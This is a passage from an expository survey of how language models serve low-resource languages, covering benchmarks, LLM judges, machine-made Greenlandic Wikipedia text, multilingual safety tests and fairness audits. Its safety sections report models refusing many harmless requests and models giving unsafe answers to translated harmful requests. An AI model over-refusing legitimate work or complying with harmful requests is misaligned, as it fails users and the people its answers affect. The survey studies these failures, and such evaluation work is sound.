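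The program that measured accuracy used the same rules as the prompt, so these figures partly measure how well the models followed instructions. Ratings by three native speakers, which are better evidence, rose from 2.0 to 4.0 out of 5, although the speakers had helped write the rules and still thought the answers sounded translated.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Kalamang grammar was a long book for linguists, whereas the Tulu rules were written for the models and took up about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The tasks also differed, since the Tulu models held conversations instead of translating. Neither study used models close to today's strongest, which may make better use of a grammar's explanations.

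### Fluent translations of the wrong recipe

*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages of eastern India that UNESCO lists as endangered. Nearly all the contributors were rural women. Some of the languages have many speakers, such as Sadri with about five million and Ho with about one million. Others, such as Kaman Mishmi, are spoken in only a few remote border areas.

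The team had six models translate recipes into English and scored the translations from 1 to 5. Nearly all the models scored higher for fluency than for preserving meaning, a pattern the team calls "fluent falsehood". The models turned Bodo recipes for silkworms into recipes for mushrooms or ordinary meat, and replaced star fruit with bamboo shoots. One Ho recipe was for drumsticks, the edible pods of a tree. A model translated it as a vegetable curry whose ingredients included soap nuts and "Wait for the elderly to wake up".

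That last mistake is easy to notice, but a recipe that says mushrooms instead of silkworms reads well, and someone who doesn't know Bodo has no reason to doubt it. The same would be true of a medical leaflet that named the wrong drug.

All six models improved when the prompt included background on the language and its speakers, sample translations and advice on preserving cultural terms. Mistral's model rose from 1, the lowest score, to 4 or more in some cases. But the paper's Sadri background mentions drumsticks, forest vegetables and tribal cooking methods, so some of the gain may come from better guesses about what a recipe is likely to contain. Even with this help, Gemini added a chopping board to a recipe that didn't mention one.

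The number of speakers did not determine the results. Most models failed almost completely on Santhali, which has millions of speakers, and did noticeably better on Khortha and Sadri, which are related to Hindi. The evidence is limited because the team had human translations of only three recipes per language. Two other models did most of the scoring, and one of them was a Gemini model, like the highest-scoring translator. However, they could compare each translation with a human one in English, so the scoring did not require knowledge of the original language.

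### How translated tests mislead

Researchers usually test a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests for 14 of 15 kinds of task, while the 160 least-resourced each have tests for one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts by topic or sentiment. The benchmarks cover two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

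Translators produced 56% of the test data from existing material, usually in English, while 36% originated in the language being tested and the rest was partly adapted. In the least-resourced languages, only about 20% originated in the language. Translation is an inexpensive way to cover many languages, but the tests keep the subject matter of the original. A model can do well on American exam questions translated into Yoruba and still do poorly on questions Yoruba speakers would ask. Translated sentences also tend to keep some English phrasing, which may make them easier for a model trained mainly on English.

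A model may also have seen the English questions and answers during training. Earlier research cited by Uppadhyay and colleagues found that this inflates its scores on the translations too. To look for memorized questions, the team compared seven recent models' results on the original questions with their results on paraphrases. On PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 68% of the combinations of model and language showed signs of memorization. On several newer tests the figure was 2% or less. But another language model wrote the paraphrases, and it writes worse in languages with little data, so the method is least reliable for those languages. A bad test is also harder to detect in a language with only one dataset, because there is no second result to check against. The survey puts the share of languages with only one dataset at 36%, though its count of 48 out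 of 219 would make it 22%.

### Judges that don't know the language

A letter or a summary is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer because it needs a judge. Native speakers are expensive and hard to find, so developers often use another language model instead. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, checked how well this works for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with about a million speakers. Six models trained on Bashkir wrote texts in it, which three judge models and three native speakers scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for correct use of Bashkir.

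| Model that wrote the texts | Judge models | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

A developer who trusted the judge models would choose GPT-2 base, a tiny model from 2019 that the speakers ranked fifth out of six. The judges' and speakers' scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.16, which could easily be chance. The correlation was higher for grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33). In pairwise comparisons, the judges rated Mistral-7B above YandexGPT, but the speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT on every criterion. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges were biased toward longer texts, though they did not test this.

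The speakers scored only 9 to 23 texts per model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, especially in the middle. The judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A frontier model might know Bashkir much better, but someone would still have to ask Bashkir speakers to find out.

YandexGPT's advantage probably comes in part from its training on Russian, which shares an alphabet with Bashkir. A model whose tokens suit other languages splits Bashkir words into fragments. GPT-2 uses an average of 7.8 tokens per Bashkir word and 1.4 per English word, while YandexGPT uses 3.8 per Bashkir word.

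### How well the strongest models do

Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a version of an English exam-style test in 42 languages. For 15 languages, it gives each model's score as a percentage of that model's English score. Here are the results in four of those languages for Anthropic's strongest public model and its smallest current one.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
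|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The differences between these languages have almost disappeared for the strongest model. It scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, which is less than the share of questions Anthropic excluded from some scores (up to 1.7%) because the model didn't answer them or a safety filter blocked them. The gap is larger for cheaper models. If Haiku got 90% right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, making more than twice as many mistakes.

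Yoruba has the lowest scores in Anthropic's table, yet it has tens of millions of speakers, several hundred times as many as Greenlandic. Anthropic says its models keep "meaningful capabilities" in languages with fewer digital resources, but the page has no figures for those languages. The test measures whether a model can understand a question and pick an answer, so a model could pass it and still write poor Yoruba.

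Open models, whose weights anyone can download, look weaker on a grammar test that covers much smaller languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has a single wrong word form, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The largest models from six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65% in the 36 with the least. Some of those 36 are dead languages, such as Gothic and Hittite, so the 65% doesn't measure performance on living small languages alone.

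These were the scores before post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. After post-training, the average fell by 2.8 points in the 36 languages and by 3.3 in the top seven. Because the models had scored only 15 points above chance in the 36 languages, compared with 48 in the top seven, they lost 18% of their advantage over guessing in the 36 languages and 7% in the top seven. Developers do most post-training in large languages, so a community choosing an open model to adapt might do better with the version from before post-training.

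### What developers disclose

Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked what developers published about 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 (15 open and 8 closed). Developers reported no results on any multilingual dataset for 35% of the releases, and they reported a safety test in more than one language for only four. For three releases, all open, they reported checking for memorized test questions, using methods designed for English.

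The survey gave each release one point for each of five disclosures, such as naming the languages tested. Open models averaged 2.47 points and closed ones 0.75. The survey covered technical reports, model cards and blog posts, so it could have missed figures published elsewhere. Developers hardly ever used the datasets that researchers had written in African or Indian languages from the start.

Nine of the 15 open releases described the mix of languages in their training data. None of the closed ones did, so an office in Greenland that wanted to use a closed model could not find out from these documents how much Greenlandic it had learned from. The office would have to run its own tests with Greenlandic speakers.

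## Machine-made text in the Greenlandic and Inuktitut Wikipedias

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and developers often train language models on them because the text is free and easy to download. Wikipedia is a small part of the English text available to a model, but it may be one of the only large sources of text in a language with few speakers. It is therefore a problem when people who don't speak the language write the articles, as happened with Greenlandic.

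### Why the Greenlandic edition closed

*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, became the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier. He found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all the articles, often by pasting in text from translation software. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted almost all of the material on the site.

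More machine-made text followed, and it became easier to produce when Google Translate added Greenlandic in 2024. Few Greenlanders wrote articles, and Wehr worried that translation software was learning from the bad articles. In 2025 he asked Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, to close the Greenlandic edition.

On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, notes that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. It says that experimental translation programs, and later tools like Google Translate, "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". The committee also mentions a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It ordered that any remaining content be moved to the Incubator,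 a Wikimedia site for trial editions, where Greenlandic speakers could start again.

The lack of writers seems to have mattered more than the machine translation, because larger editions also get bad translations and survive them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a nonprofit, the Open Knowledge Association, that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. An editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked a draft about a French noble family and found that the book page it cited did not mention the family. Other editors found more errors, and they agreed to block any of these translators who got four warnings within six months and then made another such mistake. This took several people who could read the articles and had time to check the sources, whereas the Greenlandic edition had one active administrator.

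The Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a Canadian language closely related to Greenlandic, has the same problem. MIT Technology Review audited it and estimated that over two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-made portions. The article gives no sample size or method for recognizing machine-made text, so the figure is rough. It also counts a page with one machine-made paragraph the same as a page made entirely by machine, and it leaves out the shortest pages. The machine-made share of all text on the site could therefore be much lower than two-thirds.

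### A sentence in one word

Greenlandic packs into one word what English spreads over a sentence. Bick (2022), in *A Modular Machine Translation Pipeline for Greenlandic*, takes apart the word *nerisinnaannginnakku*, "because I can't eat it":

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *neri* | eat |
| *sinnaa* | can |
| *nngin* | not |
| *nakku* | because I … it |

The parts come in nearly the reverse order of the English sentence. The part for "not" is normally *nngit*, but its last letter changes here because sounds affect each other where two parts meet. Software therefore can't reliably find the parts by looking for fixed strings of letters.

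Greenlandic has at least 400 suffixes like *sinnaa* and about 318 grammatical endings like *nakku*. On paper, a single verb with two suffixes and an ending could take

$$400 \times 400 \times 318 \approx 51 \text{ million}$$

forms. Most of these would be meaningless or ungrammatical, but the usable ones still far outnumber the forms that any collection of Greenlandic text contains. According to Bick, most words in an ordinary Greenlandic text are either missing from a translation system's training data or too rare there to learn from.

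Language models get around this partly by splitting words into pieces. Some automatic methods preserve the boundaries between meaningful parts fairly well, but this doesn't necessarily improve translations. Splitting too finely also causes errors. The Greenlandic word for an airplane, *timmisartoq*, literally means something that habitually flies, and a system that translated each part would produce that literal meaning instead of "airplane".

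Greenland's language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, chose to have experts write the rules for its translation program by hand. McGwin (2020) reported in *A new Greenlandic translation program is ready to go live in 2021* that the project had taken five years and cost 10 million Danish kroner ($1.5 million). Bick, who worked on the system, tested its word analyzer on nine million words of Greenlandic news. The analyzer did not recognize 5.9% of the words, and backup methods could guess at most of these, leaving 1.25% with no analysis. Gaps in a system like this are easy to repair by adding the missing words to the dictionary. But recognizing a word is only the first step in translating it, so these figures don't measure translation quality.

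The structure of Greenlandic also makes errors hard for outsiders to see. If a program leaves out the part for "not", the word above means "because I can eat it", but someone who doesn't know Greenlandic sees only one long word in either case.

### From a bad article to a worse translator

Judah's "doom spiral" begins when someone publishes a poor machine translation. A web crawler collects the text, and a developer trains a new model on it. That model learns the errors and produces more bad text, which someone else publishes. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

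The Language Committee's decision documents the first step, and the collection of Greenlandic web text is also well documented. *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data* (2022) describes a project that gathered over 93,000 Greenlandic sentences from around 30 multilingual websites. (Kalaallisut is the language's own name for its main, western variety.) The project also gathered over 140,000 Danish sentences, searched for ones that roughly matched the Greenlandic, and machine-translated the Danish into English. The resulting Greenlandic-English sentence pairs were used as training data, but they were too few and too noisy to improve the translation system.

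Deleting an article from Wikipedia does not remove it from collections that already contain it. Common Crawl, for example, keeps old snapshots of the web, so a developer could still train on pages that Wehr deleted years ago.

It is harder to show that a particular bad article damaged a particular model. Many developers train their models on Wikipedia, but the makers of closed models don't publish how much text they use in each language. Judah reports that neither Google Translate nor ChatGPT could count to ten in proper Greenlandic in 2025. This failure is consistent with the spiral, but a model trained on very little Greenlandic, all of it correct, might fail the same way. It is plausible, but not established, that Wikipedia's errors made these systems worse.

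Machine-made Wikipedia text can also end up in tests. WikiANN, a 2017 dataset for testing whether software can find names in text, was built automatically from Wikipedia in 282 languages. If a test contains machine-made errors, a model that has learned those errors scores higher by repeating them. Greenlandic had a more basic problem, a shortage of tests of any kind, as Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård (2024) point out in *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation*.

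Research on models that learn from other models' output has mainly used English. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this several times. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, but only slightly worse when the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round.

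*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that the decline stopped when each generation of machine text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. This is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay available. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) found in a mathematical analysis that even 1% synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

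These experiments don't settle what happens in Greenlandic, because most of them begin with plenty of good text and a model that has learned it reasonably well, whereas machine translation into Greenlandic can produce nonsense in the first round. Machine-made text also makes up a larger share of a small language. If a language has 1,000 human-written pages, adding 3,000 machine-made ones makes three-quarters of its pages machine-made, while the same addition would make no measurable difference to English.

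### Ninety-nine wrong pages in a hundred

To find web text in a small language for training, developers use a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a page is in. Even a very accurate identifier does badly when the language is rare enough.

Suppose one web page in ten million is in the language, and the identifier finds all of those pages. It also wrongly assigns one in every 100,000 other pages to the language. In a collection of a billion pages, it labels 100 pages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The share of the labelled pages that really are in the language is

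$$\frac{100}{100 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The identifier correctly classifies 99.999% of all pages as being in this language or not, yet 99% of the collected text is in other languages. For even half of the collected pages to be in the right language, it could wrongly accept only one in ten million pages in other languages.

Greenlandic is more common on the web than this invented language, but it has the same problem. In the Common Crawl figures from the first section, software labelled 0.0009% of a crawl as Greenlandic, or nine pages in a million. An identifier that wrongly labelled one page in 100,000 as Greenlandic would find ten pages in a million even if the web contained no Greenlandic. The 0.0009% therefore can't show how much Greenlandic the crawl contains unless someone checks a sample of the pages.

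Such checks have often given very poor results for other languages. In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages. The identifiers did well on ordinary test sets, but when people looked at the web text they had collected, they found that for many of the smaller languages only around 5% of it was in the right language. Better filters, including lists of words typical of each language, raised the median share in the right language from 5.5% to 71.2%.

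*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) audited 205 collections of text from five large public datasets that other researchers were already using. Each collection covered a single language or pair of languages. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Developers may have cleaned up or replaced these collections since. The audit also found that people who didn't speak a language could often spot the worst problems, so a quick look at a hundred sentences is worthwhile even when no speaker is available.

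A better identifier would not keep out bad translations, because a nonsensical Greenlandic article still consists of Greenlandic-looking words. It could even make them harder to avoid. fastText, a widely used identifier, learned partly from Wikipedia, so for a language whose edition is mostly machine-made, a program trained in this way would learn to treat machine-made text as typical. (fastText's standard version does not cover Greenlandic.)

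*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that machine-translated text is common on the web. The researchers looked for sentences that appeared online in several languages. These translations tended to be poor, which suggested that machines had made them, and they made up a large share of the web text in languages with little data. The researchers inferred machine translation from patterns in the text, without records of who or what had translated each page.

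### When speakers correct the machine

Machine translation can also help a small Wikipedia, because correcting a draft is often faster than writing an article from scratch. Wikimedia's own tool for this, Content Translation, shows a machine-made draft next to the original and can warn users or stop them from publishing if they have changed too little of the draft. But a warning doesn't help users who can't tell which changes to make.

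Judah's article also describes a more encouraging case, the Wikipedia in Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers. Fluent speakers check its articles, and the community uses the site to keep and develop the language. Greenlandic has over a hundred times as many speakers, so a small population does not explain why its edition failed. A Wikipedia can work with a few committed people, provided they know the language.

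Some Inuit developers are also building their own language tools. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that they want Inuktitut technology to remain under the community's control, partly to combat malicious uses of AI.

Corrected translations could reverse the spiral. If a speaker fixes a draft and saves both versions, each correction shows what the software got wrong, which is more useful for training than another page of unchecked text. But many translators in Greenland fear that such software will take their jobs. The newspaper editor Masaana Egede, who offers his readers a translation tool, argues that faster translation could create more work for translators. Someone would have to pay for that work, however, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia depended on volunteers.

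## Harmful and unusable chatbot answers outside the main languages

Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it to refuse requests for help with violence, crime and other harm. They do most of this safety training in English, and researchers mostly study it in English too. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 papers from the main conferences on language technology. English-only safety papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and about half of the English-only papers didn't name the language studied. Chinese, the next most common language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered some 30 languages.

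If a chatbot's English safety training doesn't carry over to a small language, people who write to it in that language may get answers that are dangerous or make no sense.

### Why safety training may not carry over

Developers typically show a model many harmful requests together with good refusals, then reward it for safer answers. A model that has learned many languages tends to process sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. If it learns to refuse a request in English, it may also refuse that request in Swahili, even if it has never seen a refusal in Swahili.

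A model can reliably recognize a harmful request in Swahili only if it understands the request. A model that knows a little Swahili may pick up the topic and start answering without recognizing the danger, and a model that knows almost none will produce nonsense. A model can also miss local harms. English training data may never mention a small country's extremist groups, so a model could understand every word of a request about them and still miss what is wrong with it.

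*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful requests in English, but to 13.7% on average when the requests were translated. The paper also describes training some smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. Safety improved almost as much in 16 languages left out of this training, including Icelandic, Maltese and Luxembourgish. A community may therefore benefit from safety training in other languages even if nobody can produce examples in its own.

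The training reduced unsafe answers but made each model worse in another way. Unsafe answers from Olmo-3-7B fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Unsafe answers from Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and it refused fewer harmless requests, but its score on a school mathematics test dropped from 63% to 51%.

### A good average that hides Swahili

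In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) compared small open models on harmful requests in ten languages. Tiny Aya is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that is small enough to run on a phone. A larger Cohere model, Command A, sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. Refusals count as safe. An answer is invalid if it isn't a natural sentence or has nothing to do with the request. The safe-response rate is the share of requests that get a safe answer, so invalid answers lower it as much as unsafe ones do.

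| Model | Average safe-response rate | Lowest of ten languages | Swahili: safe | Swahili: unsafe | Swahili: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 91.1% | 87.0% (Arabic) | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88.7% | 79.9% (Swahili) | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 53.7% (Swahili) | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 1.6% (Swahili) | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 66.2% | 19.5% (Swahili) | 19% | 37% | 44% |

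Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a respectable average despite failing almost completely in Swahili. Its average over the other nine languages is

$$\frac{10 \times 85.8 - 1.6}{9} \approx 95.2\%$$

No other model in the table does as well on those nine (Tiny Aya gets about 91%). If the test had left out Swahili, a developer choosing by average score would have picked the model that is worst in Swahili. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, and a test is much less likely to include a language with 50,000 speakers.

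Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have nearly identical averages, but Qwen3.5-4B gave twice as many unsafe answers in Swahili and three times as many invalid ones. Yong and colleagues found similar problems in older results for ten languages. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT averaged higher than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 compared with 82.2), but its lowest score was lower (62.6 compared with 70.1).

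Qwen3-4B's main problem in Swahili is that it can barely use the language, since 91% of its answers were invalid. On harmless requests, a judge model rated its answers 16 out of 100 in Swahili and 98 in English. Although only 7% of its Swahili answers were unsafe, they made up roughly four-fifths of the 9% or so that made sense.

### Nonsense and harm need different remedies

If a child has swallowed drain cleaner and a parent asks a chatbot what to do, a nonsensical answer wastes time, but the parent can see it's useless and phone someone. Fluent instructions to make the child vomit are worse, because the parent may follow them and the drain cleaner would burn the child's throat again. The ten-language test contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't include questions like this one. It also counts every refusal as safe, although a refusal wouldn't help this parent.

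Training a model on more Swahili text would reduce its nonsensical answers. Examples of refusals would do little to reduce them, because a model can't judge a request it doesn't understand. Reducing unsafe answers requires safety training in Swahili, or in enough other languages for its effects to carry over to Swahili.

A model can become more dangerous just by understanding a language better. Qwen3.5-4B covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 for its predecessor, Qwen3-4B. In Swahili, the share of invalid answers fell from 91% to 18% and the share of safe answers rose from 2% to 54%, which makes the newer model far more useful to Swahili speakers. But the share of unsafe answers, which help with harmful requests, also rose from 7% to 28%.

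### How Tiny Aya reached 87%

Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in a language when the training data included examples in that language. Few such examples exist in Swahili, so the team used translation models to translate existing requests into the target language. For some of the data, three large models then each wrote an answer, and Command A, instructed to produce only safe and helpful text, combined the best parts into one.

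The team also balanced the languages in this training data. Swahili made up 1.0% and French 1.8%, a far smaller difference than on the web. As a result, 94% of the model's responses in Swahili were safe, as were at least 87% in every language tested.

These figures partly measure how well Tiny Aya learned Command A's standards, because Command A wrote training answers and judged the test. Tiny Aya is also somewhat overcautious. In a separate English test, it refused 10.4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. But it failed to refuse fewer of the harmful questions, 15.5% compared with 32.5% for Qwen3-4B.

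The team also made three regional versions of Tiny Aya. Specializing a model this way can weaken its safety, so the team blended each version with the general model. This helped, but the regional versions' lowest safe-response rates were still 4 to 10 points below the general model's. A community that adapts an open model to its own language should therefore retest the model's safety.

The method also needs models that can already translate into the language and write it well. Tiny Aya covers 70 languages, none of them indigenous to the Americas. Translation software has often produced nonsense in Greenlandic, so machine-made safety examples could teach a model more bad Greenlandic.

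### Perfect scores in four languages

Some closed models have perfect scores on a newer test, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026). It covers 335 kinds of harm, with two requests for each kind in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese), or 2,680 requests in all. A judge model gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, in English and across all four languages.

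Those scores come from filters that blocked every request before it reached the model. They are good evidence that the filters work in these four languages, but they don't show how the models would have answered. The study also didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters block, and a filter that blocked everything would get the same perfect score.

The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages than in English. This understates the difference slightly, because English is one of the four. If $E$ is a model's English score and $A$ its score across all four, its average in the other three is

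$$\frac{4A - E}{3}$$

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, so it averaged 0.49 in the other three languages. Across all 12 models, the difference was about 0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5, the safest of the 12, went from 0.91 to 0.89.

All four languages have more than 100 million speakers and plenty of text on the web, so the results can't show whether a filter would recognize a harmful request in Greenlandic. If it didn't, it might let the request through. Blocking everything the filter couldn't interpret would be safe, but it would stop Greenlandic speakers from using the chatbot in their own language.

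### No unsafe answers in English

In September 2026, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, 2026). The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. Anyone with a good laptop could repeat this small test in about two hours.

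The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), though the calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A bigger weakness is that another small model labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and no speaker of the languages checked its labels. Bad translations could also have affected the results. Gaikwad says the test can't separate these causes and only establishes that a gap exists.

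He had started with 100 requests but dropped 25 that asked for copyrighted text. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting those answers would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English simply because it was worse at Yoruba.

### Three national languages with few speakers

The languages in these tests all have millions of speakers. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues published results for 60 languages, including Icelandic, Luxembourgish and Maltese, which have only hundreds of thousands of speakers each. The table gives the share of harmful requests that eight open models answered unsafely and, in the last two columns, the share of harmless requests they refused.

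| Model | Unsafe: English | Unsafe: Icelandic | Unsafe: Luxembourgish | Unsafe: Maltese | Harmless refused: English | Harmless refused: Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 36.3% | 20.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 33.0% | 6.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
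| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 10.3% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 1.6% |

A model's results in English poorly predict its results in other languages. Olmo and Qwen3.5-27B look equally safe in English, but in Maltese Olmo gives about 50 times as many unsafe answers. Olmo and the three Apertus models answer more harmful requests in Maltese and refuse far fewer harmless ones, so they seem to refuse less in general. Llama is safer but less helpful in all three small languages than in English, and it refuses 11.5% of harmless requests in Icelandic.

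Each language has about 2,900 harmful requests, but they are all variants of the same 200. Models wrote, translated and labelled them, and another model judged the answers. The figures count only unsafe answers, so nonsensical ones don't count as failures. By this measure, Qwen3-4B's Swahili result in the earlier table would be 7%, which is fairly good.

The team asked safety experts to check samples of the requests in 11 languages, but not in Icelandic, Luxembourgish or Maltese. The experts did not see the models' answers. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals of requests labelled harmless may have been sensible.

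### Tests written by local experts

UbuntuGuard, a test for African languages that Gaikwad describes, uses questions written by 155 African experts in various fields rather than requests adapted from an English test. UbuntuGuard found that tests centred on English overstate how safe models are in practice, and that safety filters built mainly for English became much less accurate when requests fully reflected the local language and setting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 owe their perfect scores to filters. These filters may be better than the ones UbuntuGuard tested, but the scores cover only four widely spoken languages, which is too few to tell.

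Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in their requests with local ones and left the rest of the wording unchanged. The two versions led to unsafe answers about equally often, but often not for the same requests. Of the requests that led to an unsafe answer in at least one version, only 40–45% did so in both, so a developer who tested only translations would miss many of the failures.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise in 2025 with government bodies from several other countries, including Kenya, Japan and France. They tested two open models with harmful requests in ten languages, the smallest of which still has millions of speakers, and had both people and a model judge the answers. The models' safety varied by language and type of harm, and the judge model was more reliable in some languages than in others.

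### Do small languages get the worst of both?

Critics of English-centred safety training argue that speakers of low-resource languages get answers that are both more harmful and less useful. This is often true of small models. In Swahili, Qwen3.5-4B and Ministral-3-3B gave many harmful answers and many nonsensical ones.

A model has to know some of a language before it can say anything dangerous in it, so harmful answers may be most common in languages that it knows moderately well. Olmo's results in the 60-language test partly fit this idea. It gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests in French, 24.4% in Greek and 7.8% in Amharic. But the figure for Hausa, which has little text online, was 21.8%, and it is hard to be sure of the explanation without a count of nonsensical answers.

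Larger models can avoid the problem. In automated grading, Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no unsafe answers in any of the 60 languages and refused few harmless requests. The strongest closed models now do nearly as well on exam questions in Yoruba as in English, so they are unlikely to answer a Yoruba speaker with nonsense. Their safety has probably also improved since late 2023, when a study cited by Gaikwad found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Nothing in *AIR-BENCH Live* suggests a gap of that size today, though it tested only large languages. None of these studies tested how a frontier model responds to harmful requests in a language as small as Greenlandic, so the claim that its speakers get more harmful answers from the best models is untested.

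The best models run in data centers and need an internet connection, so people in remote places can't always use them. Tiny Aya runs offline on a four-year-old iPhone, at about ten tokens per second. Small models like it are the obvious choice for a village with a poor connection, but they also have the largest known failures outside the main languages.

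## What a test on very few people can show

Most of the failures described so far came to light because someone tested a model separately on a small group. When such a test finds nothing wrong, the result alone doesn't show why. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give three possible explanations: the model may work equally well for everyone, the test may have looked for the wrong thing, or the group may have been too small to reveal a problem.

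### An audit of an audit

KAISEN is a set of programs that compares a medical model's errors across groups, looks for the cause of any gap, tries to reduce the gap, and then monitors the model in use. Roy and colleagues wanted to find out when each part stops working. That requires knowing the right answers, so they simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They did this three times and divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income and race. They measured the largest difference between any two groups in the share of sick patients the model caught, or in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. Here are five of the 15 characteristics.

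| Characteristic | Largest gap (percentage points) | Smallest gap the test could reliably detect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 50.9 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
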